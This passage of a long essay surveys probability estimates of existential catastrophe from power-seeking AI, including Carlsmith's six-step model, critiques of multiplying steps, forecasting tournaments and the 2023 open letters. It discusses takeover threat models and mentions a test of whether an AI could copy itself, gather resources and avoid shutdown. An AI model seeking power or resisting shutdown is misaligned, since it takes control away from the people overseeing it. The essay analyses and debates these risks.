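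In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%. He did not add new figures for the steps, so readers cannot see what changed his mind. The estimate would rise if the early steps came true, even if his other figures stayed the same. Anyone who now regards the first two steps as settled gets about 10% by multiplying his other four figures.

Doubling an estimate within about a year is not necessarily careless. Carlsmith later explained that a consistent person at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%. The same limit applies to going from 5% to 10%, so one doubling is unremarkable. He also argued that if people who think doom unlikely keep getting more worried, something is probably wrong with how they are forming their estimates, because they should have expected to grow calmer.

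Carlsmith had two more general doubts about his own report. He had a sense that detailed visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and he had mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it.

Carlsmith's report also took account of critics like Garfinkel, and he put less weight than earlier writers on sudden leaps in ability, self-improving machines, and a single system taking over the world. Garfinkel and others had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had drifted over the years. Carlsmith saw some of this drift but thought the central idea had stayed the same: very capable agents with the wrong objectives would have reasons to take power from us. Repairing an argument after criticism is reasonable, but an outsider may still wonder why the conclusion survived the loss of several supporting arguments.

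Later writers used Carlsmith's steps as a template. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, includes a table matching its claims to his premises.

### Why a long chain can give too low a number

Nate Soares (2021), who then ran MIRI, answered in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was much too low, and gave his own probabilities for the six steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland also gave his own probabilities for the steps.

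| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
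| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

The main benefit of working in steps is that it shows where forecasters disagree. In the table, Carlsmith and Lifland agree about when the technology will be possible and how bad losing power would be. Most of the gap between 5% and 30% comes from the third and fifth steps, so they should focus their debate on those.

Soares had a more basic complaint, which he and his colleagues call the multi-stage fallacy. People don't like to sound overconfident, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Six steps at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more steps, at 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for a six-step version.

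He added that the same trick can be used in reverse, to make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't require all three, since a mediocre research culture might be enough if the problem were easy. He said some arguments do need every step, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Forecasters therefore have to work out how many separate conditions a disaster requires.

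Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the steps are correlated, provided that each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to do. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a forgiving world, where each of six steps has a 30% chance, or a harsh one, where each has a 90% chance. The first step then has a 60% chance, and someone who gives 60% to all six gets about 5%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the harsh world, so the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84% and the sixth nearly 90%. Multiplying all six of these probabilities gives the correct answer, about 27%.

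In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a 2015 forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. He later accepted that this was far too low. He had probably treated the stages as independent, when whatever carried Trump through the early ones was likely to help him in the later ones. titotal does not reject the use of stages, because a forecaster who ignored them would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led for a while and then collapsed.

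Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was considering a higher estimate for the fifth step, because if AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage, it may well be able to do much worse.

A chain of conditions can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold, and Soares's disjunctive, because any one of several conditions is enough. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was, strictly speaking, a lower bound, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for routes like this.

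Lifland thought the steps also led readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys one that does. That is much harder to ensure if many companies and governments can build such systems. Carlsmith thought this point was important, but resisted Lifland's proposal to estimate the chance of reaching a good and stable future instead, because that estimate would also cover every other way the future could go badly.

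### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Soares thought multiplication had made the risk look too small, but Alex Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that people who multiplied were making it look too large. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity offering prizes for arguments that changed its mind about AI. Bates searched two forums for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it.

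Bates therefore surveyed 42 people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, using questions close to Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers together gave a probability of 18.7%. This is not directly comparable with the 5%, because Bates asked respondents to assume that somebody would invent human-level AI and set no 2070 deadline.

Averages hide how much people disagree, so Bates borrowed a method that Ord and two colleagues had used to study why we see no signs of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one person's answer at random, then it multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

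Most of the results are low because one low step is enough to make the whole product low. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and even a final step of 100% would not raise it. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and summarised the 5,000 results as a single figure, 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To average two forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. Critics in the comments disputed whether this was the right average. If one adviser says the risk is one in a million, another says 94%, and we think each is equally likely to be right, a fair bet would use the plain average, 47%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.4%.

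Another critic used an example with two biased coins to argue that the geometric mean gives absurd results, but the example applies only to the geometric mean of probabilities, and Bates had used the geometric mean of odds. Defenders also pointed out that the geometric mean of odds has beaten the plain average in large tests, but those tests pooled the overall opinions of different forecasters. One advocate of the method recommends the plain average for models whose assumptions cannot all be true, which seems closer to the situation here.

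Critics also objected that the computer had combined answers from different people. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others, and picking each answer from a different person removes that pattern. Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the plain average from 9.6% to 17.3%. Combining different people's answers had lowered the result somewhat, but the choice of average had a larger effect. Using the plain average and keeping each person's answers together gives nearly the same number as the simple multiplication that Bates had set out to correct.

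Bates did not want readers to make much of the 1.6%, and cared more about the spread. But the spread shows only how opinions vary among 42 people. Even if half of them held views that imply a tiny risk, there would not necessarily be a 50% chance that the risk is tiny.

### Sempere on which arguments people look for

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, tried to explain why estimates such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy, without offering a rival calculation.

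One of his reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI would be disastrous, and no community had put the same effort into arguments that it wouldn't. People who hear the case and think it is nonsense usually move on. Believers therefore have a ready answer to most objections, while the best sceptical case may never get written. If there are 50 good arguments on each side, but people have found 40 for disaster and only 10 against, even a fair reader will think the case for disaster is stronger.

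A fellow forecaster whom Sempere quoted compared this to Christian apologetics. He said Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so the debate looks lopsided even to fair-minded people. He conceded that defenders of evolution also have an answer to everything, and they are right. He also noted that people counted Garfinkel as a sceptic even though Garfinkel still thought AI "a very big deal", which showed how far the whole discussion was from ordinary opinion.

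Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from vague concepts. Many of the classic ideas date from the 2000s, when people pictured an AI with an explicitly programmed goal. Modern systems learn from data, and he could not tell which of the old worries still applied. He accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent machine would be dangerous, but not that the first human-level systems must be, since a danger may appear in milder forms first. He compared this kind of reasoning to the argument for taxing land. Because the supply of land is fixed, a tax on its value seems unable to distort anyone's decisions, but the argument runs into difficulty when someone has to work out what the land is worth without the buildings on it.

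Many people around Sempere treated Soares's reply to Carlsmith as settling the matter, and he felt some social pressure to agree. He preferred to give some weight both to the possibility that estimating the risk as a chain of steps produces answers that are too low and to the possibility that the disaster really does require several things to go wrong.

Even with these objections, Sempere's own probability of doom was about 10%, double Carlsmith's original figure and close to the revised one. He was objecting to estimates of 80% or 96%, and his essay gives little support to the view that the risk is negligible. He also put the chance of the relevant systems being possible by 2070 at only about 40%, which looks low after the progress since then.

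In the longest reply to Nuño Sempere's forum post, someone who worked on research communications at MIRI agreed that nobody had shown AI risk to be disjunctive beyond dispute. But they thought modern methods made things worse, because these methods produce systems whose inner workings even their makers do not understand. They also argued that the weakness of systems in 2023 was a reason to expect danger later rather than never. Sempere answered that a program like GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in 2020, seemed much safer than the self-improving machines people had once imagined at the same level of ability. The MIRI employee thought this was the wrong comparison, since GPT-3 was not a general intelligence of either kind.

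The MIRI employee replied that the field was old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments. Putting ten times as much effort into one side, the employee argued, matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. Sempere remarked that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue the opposite. The MIRI employee had published a list of reasons for optimism, but another reader pointed out that this was one post against a very large body of warnings.

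The MIRI employee also argued that nobody with a high estimate could persuade Sempere if he distrusted people who gave mostly arguments for doom and didn't believe that people who gave arguments on both sides could really be so worried. Sempere replied that experiments, proofs and very strong arguments could still persuade him, and that he was discounting only weak and fuzzy arguments. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open how big the discount should be. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a later forum post, shows how much the size of a discount can change an estimate. Its writer combined probabilities for 11 claims, got 37.5%, thought this far too high, and cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and anything the model had missed. A year later, the writer arrived at 17.42%.

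An employee of 80,000 Hours commented under Sempere's post that many people already apply such a discount. The employee found the worried experts fairly persuasive, discounted the experts' estimates for reasons like Sempere's, and ended up near 5%. Another reader noticed that many people ended up near 5% while few ever said 0.1%, and suspected that 5% was just a way of saying "can't rule it out".

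### Why the estimates differ so much

titotal describes the same habit with an imaginary friend called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, Ed feels that 1% would be arrogant and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed's modesty has made him wrong by a factor of about 700.

For volcanoes we can look up a better answer. titotal shows how little data helps with rarer disasters by using a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls off in a regular way as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But the data stops far short of extinction, and a trend that bent slightly downwards would make the answer a thousand times smaller. For AI the records are thinner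 still, and they concern today's systems. (Narayanan and Kapoor later built their case on this lack of comparable events.)

According to titotal, errors in the separate steps, copied opinions and ordinary biases can all make a guess about the probability of extinction far too high or too low. Such a guess isn't limited by background knowledge in the way that a guess about an unfamiliar country's population is, since people know roughly how big countries get. Some of the biases would lower the estimate, because people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and some would rather not think about extinction at all.

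titotal's most striking evidence is a survey of 912 American college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. When it asked for a percentage, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer became 1 in 30 million. Most of these people had probably never considered the question before, and someone who has studied it for years should be harder to sway. Still, changing the form of the question moved the answer by a factor of 600,000, far more than the whole distance between Carlsmith and Soares.

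## 2022 to 2026: tests of forecasters outside the community against AI experts

Carlsmith had mostly discussed AI risk with people who already worried about it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether high estimates depended on whom people talked to. It put the arguments to superforecasters, outsiders with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and gave them time to think.

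### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biological threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts as its gold standard for biological disasters, describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after further debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Prizes for well-argued written reasons gave participants a motive to share their best arguments.

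Superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

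Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Avital Morris, who worked on the institute's plans for further research, wrote that the organisers had expected argument to bring the two groups together, but that the groups disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

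The 3% estimate came from a group with ties to the AI safety community. Of the experts in the tournament, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Both groups saw the list, and people who are unsure of a number tend to stay near one they have just read.

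Despite the superforecasters' low figure, both groups gave the largest share to AI when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward for accuracy, because they would take most of a lifetime to grade and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The tournament therefore used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had proposed for such questions in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its basic form, the organisers divide good forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate with each other, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question well should do the same, because a good estimate of the truth is then the best guess at the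 other team's forecast.

In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win money only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Since any shared answer wins, they might settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, they have to do it too.

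In a randomised experiment on questions that did have answers, people rewarded in this way were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a third group that had no reward for accuracy. That is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is less clear that it leads them to the truth about AI, because people who think carefully about AI extinction still reach different figures. Karger and Monrad's team also recognised that forecasters may adjust their answers if they expect the others to be biased. Their remedy was to recruit people with strong track records, although nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

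The tournament asked each participant for a personal forecast and for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The people who predicted others best tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Superforecasters were about as good as the experts at predicting the experts, and better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small group who spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so part of the score may measure how well they know their own community. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for the low probabilities, and critics who worry about insularity in the AI safety community should have the same worry about superforecasters.

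### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Participants complained that discussion in the tournament had tailed off over the months, and one superforecaster noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed a smaller study partly to address such complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this study, which ran in April and May 2023.

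The researchers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other 11 participants were people whom the researchers expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and others came from the wider effective altruism community.

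The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for worry and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. Only a little of the small overall change came from the debate itself.

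In a survey at the end, each side summarised most of the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation for their disagreement. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same complaint against Carlsmith.

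The definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap. It covered only extinction, or a world economy or population that stays tiny for a million years, so a future in which billions of people survive but hold no power would not count. But when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

### What they disagreed about

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that machines would take much longer to master the physical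 world. They also thought that society might choose not to use powerful systems widely, and that it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places.

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life miserable for most people. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them happens:

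| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the near-agreement in the bottom row is little evidence of what will happen. It does show that most of the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. They doubted that things would go badly wrong this century, and especially that everyone would die. The sceptics put the chance that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.02%, while the other group put it at 12%, which is 600 times higher.

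Rosenberg's team traced much of this to differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations, much as Sempere had.

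A main aim of the study was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Participants and researchers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. Yet learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

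Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, would halve their probabilities of doom by 2030. The answer would be expected to push the groups further apart. One concerned participant, at 30%, would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates either way. It can be sensible to follow colleagues one trusts to notice new evidence, and the study's researchers thought this the more likely explanation. But a community whose members watch one another this closely can also spread a mistake, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which was happening.

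### Did the selection guarantee the result?

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one superforecaster thought it a bad sign for the concerned group's arguments that careful people had spent so long on them without being persuaded. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters.

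The participant was right about that, but choosing people from both ends guarantees only that the gap is wide at the start. People selected for extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones later, even if nobody persuades them, because their first answers were extreme partly by chance. A domain expert from the sceptical group added that the sceptics could easily have gone up by a few points if closer study had exposed flaws in their thinking. The result is therefore some evidence of how hard it was to change these participants' minds.

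The follow-up had deep discussion, but its participants were chosen for their views, so it tells us less about superforecasters in general. One superforecaster pointed out that the 2022 tournament had drawn on a much broader group, whose forecasts had not changed much either. However, that group had spread its attention over 59 questions, and its discussion was shallow. A study in which randomly chosen superforecasters each spent 80 hours on the question would come closer to settling the matter.

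### The questions that now have answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions (counting each date separately) had resolved. One of the AI questions concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

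The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
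| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given the actual Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. On that result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally on the speed of AI should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it would be a mistake to multiply their ratios, which would give about 65 to one.

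Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were more overoptimistic about green technology than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of tournament participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend.

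The institute had hoped that these results would help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they gave almost no help, because participants who had done well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who had done badly.

### Todd's scoring

Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

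Some of the misses were large. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined a forecasting panel run by the institute and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but the score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of them.

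Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he marked down his own forecasts too. The comparison also leans towards test scores and company revenue, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Even so, nearly all the errors about AI's abilities were underestimates. *AI 2027* was one of the closest detailed forecasts, although Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred.

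### How much the low numbers are worth

In 2023 a critic of doom forecasting could make a good argument from the tournament that people should prefer the superforecasters' estimate. Superforecasters had the best record of anyone at predicting world events, most of them were outside the AI safety community, and they still put the probability of extinction at 0.38% after hearing that community's arguments.

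The argument is weaker now. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically stayed open for months, and on AI they have done worse than the experts they were supposed to correct. They are still worth listening to on extinction, which depends partly on wars, governments and emergency planning, subjects they arguably know better than programmers do. But that doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general.

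Their mistake about speed does not show that 3% is right either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as profoundly, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times higher, so most of the gap comes from disagreement about how likely catastrophe would be if such AI arrived, which test scores do not measure.

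Fast progress bears on that chance a little, because one of the sceptics' reasons for optimism was that the world changes slowly, leaving people time to notice a danger and respond. Anyone who relied on this should be less confident after the last two years. How much less is a matter of judgment, since the sceptics also relied on the difficulty of killing everyone, and results in mathematics don't affect that.

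The extinction forecasts remain almost untested. People who say 0.38% and people who say 3% both expect humanity to be here next year, so its survival to the end of 2026 gives almost no reason to prefer either forecast. Morris noticed that on many of the tournament's early questions, people who were very worried about 2100 made the same near-term predictions as people who weren't, so the answers could not show which group was right.

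The next large batch of forecasting questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have badly misjudged timing again, but people could still disagree as much as before about what such a system would do.

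## 2023 to 2026: Hacker News objections, open letters and surveys of AI researchers

Participants in the forecasting studies spent weeks on the arguments about AI and extinction. Many programmers encountered the same arguments in three much shorter documents published in the first half of 2023 and discussed on Hacker News.

Staff of Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted *AGI in sight* on LessWrong in February. They saw a significant chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years, and thought nobody knew how to make it safe. They could not think of any remaining obstacle that would hold up a serious effort for more than six months.

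In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed it (*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*). A commenter on *FLI open letter*, the LessWrong post that reproduced the text, worried that it was too easy to sign with a false name.

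The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for making the prevention of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's staff checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

### Who gains from a warning

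When the Center's statement reached the front page of Hacker News, the most common objection was that AI companies wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed, and a costly licensing system would hurt their companies less than it would hurt a start-up.

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis suspected the pause letter of helping companies that were behind OpenAI. OpenAI had the most powerful model, so a ban on training anything stronger would stop it from advancing while others caught up, including several that employed people who had signed. Regulatory capture, by contrast, would help the leading companies. Almost any limit on AI will help somebody, so showing that someone gains from a proposal is a weak objection to it.

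Defenders of the statement pointed out that most of the signatories were academics, who had no commercial reason to keep start-ups out of the market. Critics replied that professors might still prefer to talk about extinction, because they can sign a statement about it and carry on as before, and because it draws attention away from present harms that they contribute to and could do something about.

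Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell a product. His company may or may not benefit from it now, since a sincere person can also favour rules that happen to suit them.

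Hacker News users make the same accusation against people who don't run companies. In a later thread, one user wrote that being a doomsayer had brought Yudkowsky more "money, power, and worship" for less effort. Another user, hollerith, replied that Yudkowsky already got enough donations as a promoter of AI to pay himself and a research team, so he had little need to change sides. The reply answers the accusation well enough, but neither user discussed whether the forecast is right.

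### The gap with Hacker News

A LessWrong reader followed a link from *AGI in sight* to Hacker News and found people there dismissing "the entire community as crazy". The reader thought LessWrong was partly to blame, because its most active members seemed to treat 10 or 15 years as the longest that dangerous AI could take to arrive, while most researchers working on language models would probably consider that closer to the shortest. The reader was tired of hearing that those researchers lacked a "bird's eye view", and wanted more varied estimates and an explanation of where they came from, so that people on Hacker News could at least discuss the gap.

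Someone replied that both sides had good points, and that LessWrong had "alienated the very people you need" by not engaging with engineers respectfully and on their terms. The same person agreed with the Hacker News commenters that AI can do serious damage without being generally intelligent, and was already doing so.

Elsewhere under the post, one commenter did not want anyone to think its view was common in machine learning, and another bet that ten authors from leading conferences could name more than ten distinct obstacles. The reply was that most researchers see only their own part of the field. As evidence, a commenter described meeting computer scientists who worked on language and had been "utterly blindsided" when ChatGPT solved problems they had expected to stay unsolved for years.

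The Conjecture staff had also asked readers who knew of an obstacle to say that it existed but not what it was, in case that helped someone overcome it. One reader defended this, arguing that people who are wrong about an obstacle have no reason to describe it, and people who are right would speed up the disaster by doing so. Others said the secrecy made the argument impossible to check. I only partly agree with their objection to secrecy itself, but I fully agree that it makes the forecast less persuasive, because an engineer who doubts a forecast will want to discuss exactly these details.

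The post's claims about the speed of AI progress have proved more accurate than its critics expected. One critic said they would have been more worried if an AI had produced a real scientific breakthrough, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that this "seems unlikely at this point". Mathematicians had such a proof, found with the help of AI, in November 2026. But the post also claimed that AI in February 2023 was superhuman at nearly every task with a benchmark, and the critics were right that it was not. Programmers who could see that this claim was false had a reason to distrust the rest of the post.

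### Hinton, Bengio and the people who signed

The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized AI doom forecasting as both speculative and insular in a dialogue that Marginal Revolution excerpted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. He said that people worried about AI begin with a couple of assumptions, add "one dubious assumption after another", and reach conclusions far beyond anything experience supports. He blamed this on their community, which he said prides itself on brainpower and ignores evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and "real AI".

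The advocates' main answer is that the people who built real AI are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Bengio (2023) wrote in April that he had signed the pause letter. Hinton left Google the same year to warn about the danger. Both signed the Center's statement, along with more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). *The Problem*, a LessWrong post that urges governments to act, notes that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists: Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

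After this, critics could no longer say that only outsiders were worried. It is harder to tell what each signatory believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He worried about catastrophes from AI and robots because they act on the physical world and one flaw can affect every copy of a system, but he expected people to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" would come before any truly dangerous ones.

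Even Hinton's estimate is hard to pin down. *The Problem* quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%. These figures need not conflict, since he gave no time limit for the higher one, but people who cite Hinton can choose either.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the statement when it came out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%. If we take 15% for Hinton and 0.01% for LeCun, the average of the three is about 12%, while Bates's method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.6%. All three know how neural networks work, so a person who wants to defer to them still has to decide whose forecast to trust. As Alexander points out, LeCun now runs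 an AI company worth $3 billion, so researchers who aren't worried can also be suspected of ulterior motives.

Later petitions had many more signatories but were no better as evidence of expert opinion. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatories to one such petition. Bengio, Hinton and Russell headed the list, with the businessman Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve Bannon near them. Such a list shows that concern is widespread, but not what share of AI researchers agree, because nobody can count the researchers who saw it and chose not to sign.

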